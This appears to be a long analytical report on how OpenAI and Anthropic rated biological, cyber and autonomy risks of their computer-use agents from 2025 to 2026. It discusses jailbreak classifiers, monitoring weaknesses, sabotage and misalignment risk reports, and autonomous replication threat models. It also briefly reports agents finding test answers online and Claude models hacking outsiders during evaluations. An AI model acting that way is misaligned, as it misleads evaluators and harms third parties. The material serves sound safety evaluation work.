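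The test results were mixed. Deep research scored around 70 percent on unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge gained by doing the work. This was above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts, which was 63 percent, but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. On open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, it scored 28 percent, against 42 percent for the median expert. Specialists who tried the model judged that it would not fully enable the average novice. The tests on which it beat experts were mostly multiple choice, and a novice in a laboratory has no list of answers to choose from, so the Medium rating was defensible.

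### When an agent can look up the answers

Browsing also made the tests harder to trust. Many dangerous-capability tests use published problems, and people post the solutions online. A model that finds a solution gets credit for a skill it may not have. Researchers call this contamination, and they used to worry about it mostly in training data, where a developer can filter out the test questions. An agent with a browser can find the answers during the test.

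The problem was clearest in the hacking challenges. OpenAI ran over a hundred public challenges with and without browsing, and counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. It then read the browsing attempts, removed those in which the model had found hints or solutions, and recalculated the success rate for single attempts.

| Level of challenge | Twelve attempts, no browsing | Twelve attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
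|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With the contaminated attempts removed, the success rates with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability. The correction did not affect the cyber rating, because even the uncorrected scores fell short of the High indicator, which OpenAI did not publish.

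The correction leaves a non-random sample of attempts, since a model is more likely to find a solution online for a well-known challenge than for an obscure one. It can also exclude lookups of a kind that would help a real attacker, who may face a system with a known flaw and a published method of exploiting it. OpenAI partly allowed for this by not counting write-ups of different challenges as contamination.

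SecureBio's 350 virology questions were unpublished, so the model could not find the answers, but browsing still raised its score because it found useful background information. That is real help to a user, and a test without browsing would miss it. Developers therefore need unpublished tests that they can run with browsing on. OpenAI said it would build more of them and would also block sites that contain answers. In April, it published o3's results on its existing hacking challenges only for runs without browsing.

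### The April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, one day before it released o3. The new version tracked a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions, and assigned the rest to its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

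The company also removed Low and Medium, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. This seems inconsistent with its statement seven weeks earlier that the Medium ratings for deep research were one reason for strengthening its safeguards. However, neither level could block a release. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but regretted the loss, because the lower levels had let people place a model on a scale and discuss how close it was to danger. For example, the old scale recorded an increase in cyber ability from Operator to deep research, but both would have been below High on the new one.

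OpenAI split "Model autonomy" into three topics. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category because runaway progress in AI would be a distinct and possibly irreversible harm, and because it already had separate tests for self-improvement. It made long-range autonomy a research category, along with autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources). OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. It promised to develop tests for them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

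As a result, greater autonomy no longer raised a model's tier by itself. Under the old framework, a model that could survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it. Under the new framework, that ability counts only if it brings the model to a biological, cyber or self-improvement threshold. OpenAI still tests new agents, but only tests in those three categories decide their tier.

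Mowshowitz objected strongly. He thought autonomy was advancing too quickly to call the threat immature, and cited RepliBench, a new benchmark that in his view showed models were close to replicating themselves. He also rejected the principle behind the change, which he described as defending only against moves that one can lay out in detail. He argued that a developer facing a system smarter than itself should expect dangers it has not thought of, and that the old framework had at least included a heading for "unknown unknowns". He wanted OpenAI to define High and Critical for the research categories immediately and to judge them qualitatively until it had better tests.

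Stein-Perlman approved of having the new categories, but he could not tell when, or whether, OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy, which might be the capability that determines whether a model needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's promise to publish results also covered only the tracked categories. His objection seems the more practical one. A developer can reasonably decline to set a threshold when the threat model is immature, but it should still measure the ability and report the result, as OpenAI had done for Operator in January.

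Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion from its framework, and that the heading for unknown unknowns had never made sense. Mowshowitz argued that persuasion could be irreversible in a way OpenAI's criteria don't cover, since persuaded people may not want to undo the effect. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found a similar split among other experts. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle a risk that is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might deprioritise risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

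Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. Previously, it would release only models rated Medium or below. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule used a model's risk rating after safeguards. Mowshowitz considered the two rules functionally the same on this point and doubted that the safeguards would work under either.

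### The o3 Operator decision

On May 23, OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3 but kept the developers' version on GPT-4o. The *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains the risk tier in one paragraph. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in all three tracked categories. It applied the same ratings to o3 Operator because that model was a variant of o3 with minimal additional training, had no "native access" to a coding environment or terminal, and scored below o3 on OpenAI's biological tests.

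This is the clearest case of an inherited determination among OpenAI's agents, and how far it can be relied on depends on what OpenAI had tested in April. Mowshowitz had pointed out that an assessment under the new framework clears a model only for a fixed set of conditions, and that the developer has to test again if those conditions change.

The original determination was recent and detailed. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 solved 59 percent of the professional hacking challenges, but could not complete an attack on either of two simulated networks unless the testers gave it part of the solution in code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of four hard challenges. o3 was much closer to the High threshold in biology, where OpenAI repeated its statement that its models were on the cusp of High, so even a small gain in capability could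 matter. In July, OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent, which had a terminal, might have reached High in biology, although *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* describes the agent's test results as similar to o3's.

Stein-Perlman's criticism of the framework also applies to o3 Operator. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it needs an upper bound to say that a model is below High. He suggested adding a safety buffer, an estimate of how much better the model might do with better prompting or tests. OpenAI does not mention a buffer in the framework, so o3 Operator inherited a rating with no stated margin.

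The claim of minimal training is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI said the additional training taught the model when to ask for confirmation, when to refuse and how to follow company policy, none of which should make a model more dangerous. But in January OpenAI had needed two kinds of training to teach GPT-4o to use a screen, and it did not explain how o3 learned to do so. Either o3 already had this ability and the April card reported no test of it, or the additional training made the model more capable as well as more cautious.

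OpenAI could also rely on the footnote in its framework that ordinarily exempts fine-tuned versions of a below-High model from additional safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company in April for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Goldman and Kahn. OpenAI did rerun its biological tests for this model, which is more than the footnote seems to require.

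The missing terminal is a strong argument for the cyber rating. In April, o3 had attempted the hacking tests on a Linux machine loaded with standard attack tools, so OpenAI had already tested the model with better equipment than Operator gave it. The missing terminal is weaker evidence that the agent could not run code at all, because many websites offer a coding environment inside the browser. In January, OpenAI asked Operator to run protein-structure software in an online notebook, and it succeeded twice in ten attempts. Operator could also use a browser to complete most of the steps needed to rent a server. These routes were slow and unreliable for the January model, and OpenAI blocked some websites and monitored use, but the routes still make "native" an important qualification.

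OpenAI gave no scores for the biological comparison, did not name the tests, and did not say whether it had used a version trained not to refuse. The last omission matters because o3 Operator had received extra refusal training, which could have lowered its score even if its knowledge was unchanged. If OpenAI did use a non-refusing version, the result is good evidence that o3 Operator had gained no biological knowledge. But few people would expect computer-use training to teach a model virology, so the more important question was what o3 Operator could do with the knowledge it already had.

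OpenAI's April tests answer part of that question. OpenAI ran several of the biological tests on o3 with browsing, which added 7 points to its score on practical knowledge. A non-refusing o3 with browsing was also the only version to beat the median expert at explaining faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI still placed o3 below High after seeing these results, so its decision took account of an agent that searches and reads. The simulated network attacks also included runs with browsing. The inherited tier was reasonable in these respects.

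The tests OpenAI listed for o3 did not cover an agent that acts through web pages by filling in forms, placing orders and opening accounts. In January, OpenAI had identified two tests that computer use could plausibly affect, one involving biological tools and suppliers and the other replication. It did not list either for o3 and reported no repeat of either for o3 Operator. The first Operator had failed both largely because it misread text on the screen, and o3 was better equipped to read such text because it could crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasoned. Those failures were the strongest evidence for Operator's Low ratings in January, and they were therefore also the evidence most likely to be out of date in May.

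A new replication result could not have changed the tier, because OpenAI had made replication a research category five weeks earlier. In April, METR had estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and found it more capable than any other public model, but that finding did not count toward the tier either. For biology, a high score on the January test alone would probably not have justified a High rating, since placing an order is one of the easier steps for a human attacker. But OpenAI had already adapted the test to a browser, and running it again would have shown whether the new model still failed at the one capability the product added.

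## From May 2025: Anthropic's computer-use models under ASL-3 and later policy

In the week that OpenAI moved Operator to o3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both could operate a computer, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, like every earlier Claude model, and Opus 4 under ASL-3.

### What Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action", according to its *System Card* (2025) for the two models. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, and it left open a return to ASL-2. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent two months later.

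Anthropic had made part of this decision before Opus 4 was ready. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed at ASL-2 but did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and gave people in trials some uplift. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to need practice running them.

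Under its policy's rule of precautionary designation, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it was uncertain whether the model needed that standard. Its launch announcement presented ASL-3 as a choice, since the policy also lets the company deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. A requirement sets a stronger precedent, because Anthropic could drop a voluntary precaution with the next model, but the rule would cover every later model that the company failed to clear.

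The evidence came from biology. Anthropic reported three advances by Opus 4 in its CBRN evaluations: better performance on tasks about acquiring a virus, more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert testers, and "enhanced tool use and agentic workflows". Several outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 improved more modestly on Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic judged that it remained below the level of concern.

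Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some helpful-only versions. It collected every score from every snapshot into a report for its decision-makers. Because one snapshot might do best in biology and another in hacking, Opus 4 could appear in the report with a mixture of strengths that no single version had. This gives the assessment some margin for error, which Stein-Perlman found missing from OpenAI's framework. A team separate from the one that ran the tests criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose the level.

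### Whether computer use played a part

Agent skills contributed to the decision, since tool use is one of the three improvements Anthropic named, but computer use itself apparently did not. Anthropic did not mention computer use when explaining the determination, and tested it under a separate heading, "Agentic safety", along with malicious coding. For computer use, Anthropic checked whether somebody could use the feature to cause harm and whether hidden instructions on a web page could hijack it. The ten biological evaluations cover topics such as acquiring a weapon, long virology tasks, laboratory knowledge and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and none of their titles refers to operating a computer.

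Sonnet 4 is the best evidence that computer use was not why Opus 4 was placed under ASL-3. Sonnet 4 had the same computer-use feature and went on sale the same day, but it stayed at ASL-2.

This leaves untested Anthropic's October 2024 expectation that computer use might worsen the risks of models at ASL-3 or above. Opus 4 was the first model at that level. A finding that computer use added to the biological risk would not have changed Opus 4's tier, because the model was already going to ASL-3 and would have needed far greater abilities to reach ASL-4. The same finding could have changed Sonnet 4's tier. Sonnet 4 knew less biology but could also look things up, fill in forms and keep working through a long task, the kind of help that Anthropic's specialists had highlighted. To learn whether computer use could push a model over the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic needed to test a model somewhat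 below it.

### The protections

The main ASL-3 defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and interrupt it when they detect a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, permissible uses close to a threat, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop long chains of assistance, not requests for facts anyone can look up, such as the formula of sarin. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat both the model's training and the classifiers.

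Besides the classifiers, Anthropic uses slower monitoring systems that review traffic after the fact, and it rewards outside researchers for finding jailbreaks. When someone finds one, Anthropic generates many variations on it and trains a new classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Vetted customers with legitimate biological work can apply for exemptions.

The published results suggest that the classifiers work against simple requests. In single-question tests on forbidden topics, Anthropic found that Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 percent of the time, slightly less often than Sonnet 3.7, and attributed the difference partly to Opus 4's greater biological ability. With the classifiers running, Opus 4 gave no harmful answers on biology, and its overall figure rose to 98.76 percent. However, the threat Anthropic had described involves exchanges of many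 questions, which these tests did not cover.

Anthropic says its ASL-3 security measures include more than 100 controls. Two people must approve access to the model weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The company also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit would force a thief to copy them out slowly, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

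Anthropic trained the classifiers on prompts and completions, and did not explain how they handle an agent's screenshot of a web page or its click on an order button. The classifiers should flag a harmful plan written out in words, but the same plan seems harder to catch when an agent carries it out as a series of clicks, each harmless by itself. The slower monitoring might detect the pattern.

### Later models, Claude for Chrome and Claude Cowork

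Anthropic kept its later Opus models at ASL-3 through 2025 and continued to assess computer use separately from catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, released in August, again covers computer use under agentic safety and puts the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations in a separate section. In November, Anthropic named computer use among the main strengths of Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, which was at ASL-3 for other reasons.

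Two products brought these skills to ordinary customers. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic began piloting in August 2025, is a browser extension that lets Claude click and type in the customer's browser. Claude Cowork, introduced in January 2026, is a desktop agent that works with files on the user's computer. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a separate risk level for either product, and each inherited the level of whichever Claude model it ran.

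The policy of the time allowed this because adding a browser extension to an existing model did not by itself require a full assessment. It is a little odd, however, that if a customer can switch between an Opus and a Sonnet model, the same extension, with the same logins and permissions, may move between ASL-3 and ASL-2.

Having the extension inherit the model's safety level is sensible if the danger lies almost entirely in what the model knows. The protections should also carry over to the product, because Anthropic committed to running the same classifiers in every environment, including those of other companies that sell access to Claude. But this approach has the same weakness that affected o3 Operator. The determination for Opus 4 rested on biological tests, and none was identified as testing the model through a browser, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the inherited level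 accounted for what the extension adds.

### The February 2026 policy

GovAI notes that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has a different structure. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety plans and rules for Risk Reports, which are periodic published arguments about how dangerous its models are. The rules provide for external review and redactions. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors, and the AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix too.

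*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints against Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that version 3 of the company's policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic is much better able to raise standards across the industry when it is at the frontier.

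Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei's defence does not really answer that charge. A pause commitment is valuable because it binds the company when it has a lot to lose by pausing, so it gives little assurance if the company can revise it away just before then. But the old policy also had a problem, which Opus 4 had exposed. A rule with heavy consequences for crossing a threshold works badly when the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

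The revision makes the tier less consequential for a computer-use agent. Under the old policy, evidence that browser access raised a model to the next level could have halted a launch until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would now consider that evidence as part of an argument about overall risk and decide what to do about it.

Anthropic also kept changing the policy, issuing four further versions by July 8, 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons since the previous report.

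### How launch documents place a model now

In 2025, Anthropic's website summary of the Claude 4 models listed a safety level for each. The website's entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists a capability category instead. Anthropic deployed the model with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

The new labels describe a model's capabilities, whereas an ASL described the protections Anthropic applied to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon. This is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches CB-2 when it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed the 5.1 models at CB-1, acknowledging some uncertainty.

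| Launch | Placement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 | Its own determination, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | ASL-2 | Its own determination |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | None announced | Inherited from the model in use |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | None announced | Inherited from the model in use |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Assessed, then given Opus 5's protections |
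| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Their own determination |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Below CB-2 | Their own determination |

The other two judgments in the 5.1 card concern autonomy and are stated as levels of risk. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below the company's human researchers. It raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons. The launch document therefore still includes a determination about weapons, but its misalignment assessment relies partly on a report that covers many models.

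Anthropic attributed that increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Calvin's list includes incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and a letter telling Congress that misconfiguration explained them better than misaligned goals did. The company later walked back the letter. Computer use had made no visible difference to the tier in May 2025, but in August 2026 what models did with tools and a network to act on was enough to worsen a risk rating. The higher rating has limited practical effect because "low" still meets the standard that Anthropic recommends to the industry.

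### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic had tried out this kind of argument before the new policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. METR reviewed that report and the first one under the new policy, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the later report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk in the section on automated research.

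The misalignment argument in the August report has eight main claims, most of which concern either how likely the models are to be misaligned or whether Anthropic would catch the problem in time. One part covers customers' use of the models, which would include browser extensions and desktop agents. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm is less likely from this use than from use inside the company, and only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it arises. The emphasis on internal use is understandable, because models inside the company can work on the systems that train their successors, but as a result the main public argument about misalignment only incidentally covers the products most people use.

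Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well.

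They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This kind of agreement is temporary. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the case, and Anthropic released two further versions of its top model within three months of the report. Anthropic's arguments about computer use in October 2024 had the same limitation. The company acknowledged some of the difficulty, listing among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that they realise they are being tested more often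 than it thinks.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the underlying systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. It commented on a draft, after which METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions.

Anthropic responded most clearly to the terms of the review. Five days before the review appeared, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Under that arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It still rated the risk as low when it released its next model.

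### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released that model on November 9, 2026, in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong protections against biological and cyber misuse. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Access to a dangerous ability now depends on the customer, an approach that Anthropic began on a small scale with the exemptions for Opus 4.

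Anthropic found that the model had not reached CB-2, that its misalignment risk remained low, and that it did not trigger the threshold for automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the first finding and tentatively with the second, but disagreed with the third. The card's section numbers, as he gives them, show that Anthropic still reports agentic safety separately from the evaluations under its policy, as it did for Opus 4.

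The biological evidence included an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems for 16 hours. In one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. These results support a finding below CB-2, because a model that can't distinguish new ideas from minor variations is a poor replacement for a rare expert.

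The teams had significant trouble with the products and tools through which they used the model, which Anthropic noted did not necessarily reflect on the model's ability. Better tools might therefore have produced better scores, and Anthropic continually improves its tools. Mowshowitz also wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how close the model came to it, the same problem as in October 2024.

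He bases his disagreement about automated research on METR's findings. A few days before the launch, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had based its September judgment largely on a comparison with its own staff, whom the model could not match. Both findings can be true, because a model may make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them.

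Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute. METR had far more access for this assessment than for the October review, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors develop AI faster. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

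## July 2025: the evidence behind ChatGPT agent's High biological designation

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research and Operator in one model from the o3 family. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same day, the model could click and type in a visual browser like Operator's and use connectors to access a customer's data in services such as Google Drive. It also had a terminal, but OpenAI limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) also lists a text-only browser for simpler searches. All the tools ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file in the browser, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

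Deep research could not log in to websites or click through them, and Operator was poor at long analysis. OpenAI found that customers often gave Operator jobs that suited deep research better. It combined the two in ChatGPT agent, which it offered to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers from the first day.

### The determination

Following a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that a novice could use the model's help to cause serious harm with a biological weapon. It found the agent below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The agent was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*.

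OpenAI's High designation was precautionary, like the one Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 in May, although OpenAI's framework did not require it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a thread reproduced in *GPT Agent is standing by* (2025) that OpenAI classifies a model as High if, before any safety controls, it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The framework's written definition is more demanding because it requires that a model *can* give novices meaningful help. The agent met Gu's definition, but OpenAI did not know whether it met the written one and treated it as High anyway.

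Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was more definite about the danger. He wrote on social media that without its safeguards the agent could narrow the knowledge gap between novices and experts, Nolan reports. He considered that gap especially important in biology because materials are easier to obtain than they are for nuclear weapons, so security depends more on few people having the knowledge and laboratory skill. Barak agreed that OpenAI could not be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

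### The cumulative argument

OpenAI's short explanation for the rating was that the agent was only an incremental improvement on earlier models, but those models were already on the cusp of High. It argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but together "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".

Suppose the threshold is 100 on an invented scale, and four successive models score 90, 94, 97 and 99. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will never see a large change, because no gain exceeds four points. But if the tests are accurate only to within five points, the fourth model may be over the threshold. The developer can notice this only by comparing the model with the threshold, as OpenAI's definition requires.

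In May, OpenAI had rated the o3 version of Operator below High largely because it was a close variant of o3, which was below High. ChatGPT agent also performed much like o3 on many tests, so the same reasoning could have put it below High too. The cumulative argument OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent is an improvement because it does not rely on similarity to a borderline model as proof of safety.

However, it does not show which step crossed the threshold. On the invented scale, the model that scored 97 might also be above 100. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* therefore argues that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous biological ability in o3 either. OpenAI did not reopen o3's rating when it announced the agent's.

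The company had also expected its models to reach High soon, even without new tools. On June 18, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). His main concern was novices reproducing threats that experts already understood. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted the same day, described the safeguards the company was adopting as its models improved. Its framework requires staff to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. OpenAI therefore had less reason to put off a High rating in July than it would have had in April.

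### OpenAI's own biology tests

OpenAI used four sets of questions to measure biological knowledge. It ran a helpful-only version of the agent on at least two of them.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about each of the five stages of making a biological threat; another model grades them against an expert rubric | None given | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
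| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, using text and images | Average 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain in 108 short answers how to correct a serious error in a laboratory procedure | Median expert 42%; consensus of experts 54% | The best score of any model, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer unpublished multiple-choice questions about things people learn mainly from experience or from colleagues | 80th percentile of experts 63%; consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

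The long-form questions provide little information about ChatGPT agent. In April, versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini also scored above 20 percent at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation, the point at which it stops distinguishing between models.

The virology set, which SecureBio wrote, had a similar problem. Even GPT-4o, the model behind the first Operator, scored above the human average. The agent did no better than earlier models, even with a browser and no safety training. In August, on SecureBio's advice, OpenAI switched to a harder version in which a question can have several correct answers. The *GPT-5* system card reports that the median expert scored 22.1 percent on that version and that every model OpenAI plotted scored higher.

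Progress is clearest on ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI removed the answer choices, so the model had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. The agent with browsing did better than any earlier model but worse than the median scientist.

ChatGPT agent's lead over o3 depends partly on a correction to o3's score. In April, OpenAI had published a score of 43 percent for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, higher than the agent's score in July. OpenAI then made further efforts to remove contamination, and o3's score fell. In its August tests, the company blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag attempts that looked like cheating, and had people review every flagged attempt. OpenAI was right to correct the score, but the change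 in how it handled looked-up answers was enough to change which model came first.

Browsing somewhat improved the agent's score on the tacit knowledge test, and the agent outscored the 80th-percentile expert, as did every other model OpenAI tested. OpenAI wrote in August that o3 was "still the highest performing model" on this test. The agent therefore had a clear lead over o3 on only one of the four sets.

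OpenAI also hired Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, to test whether the model without safeguards could help design new threats. Its experts found that the model could summarise published work effectively, but they did not find that it helped significantly in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the sessions as Critical. These results support placing the agent below Critical but have little bearing on High, which concerns novices and known threats.

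OpenAI did not list the January test, in which Operator tried to use online biological tools and suppliers, among its evaluations of ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent had a similar browser but added a stronger model and a terminal, so repeating the test would have measured how those additions affected performance on the same task. OpenAI instead relied on SecureBio and other outside experts to try tasks of this kind by hand.

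### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT website. They found it better than o3 at tasks that benefit a lot from finding and analysing several sources, and roughly as good at other tasks. They thought its ability to find and analyse sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

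SecureBio wanted to know whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not. It selected hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly no more than three times in ten, and control questions that o3 always answered correctly. At least one human expert had answered each of them. Working by hand, the testers could cover only a small part of each benchmark:

- In the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions and failed the 15 hard ones, just as o3 had.
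- In two unpublished tests, on human pathogens and on molecular biology, it scored below o3. SecureBio used five hard and five control questions from each.
- In World-Class Biology, which asks for expertise that few scientists have, it answered 4 of 10 questions correctly. Over ten runs, o3 had averaged 1.5.

The two low scores are not a fair measure of the agent. While SecureBio was running those tests, the agent stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and coding, and began answering after a single step, usually about 15 seconds long. OpenAI described this as an apparent change in the agent's functionality. The test on human pathogens dealt most directly with practical work on dangerous organisms, so OpenAI lost some of the most relevant evidence.

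The World-Class Biology result is the best numerical evidence that the agent could do something o3 could not. SecureBio chose ten questions that o3 typically got wrong and that depended mainly on a comprehensive search of the literature. Some required a fact that appears in only one publication, and others required a particular set of publications. o3 later averaged 44.1 percent on the full benchmark, compared with 15 percent on these ten questions. The result therefore supports the narrow claim that the agent could answer some literature questions that o3 got wrong, but does not show that it was more than twice as good at biology.

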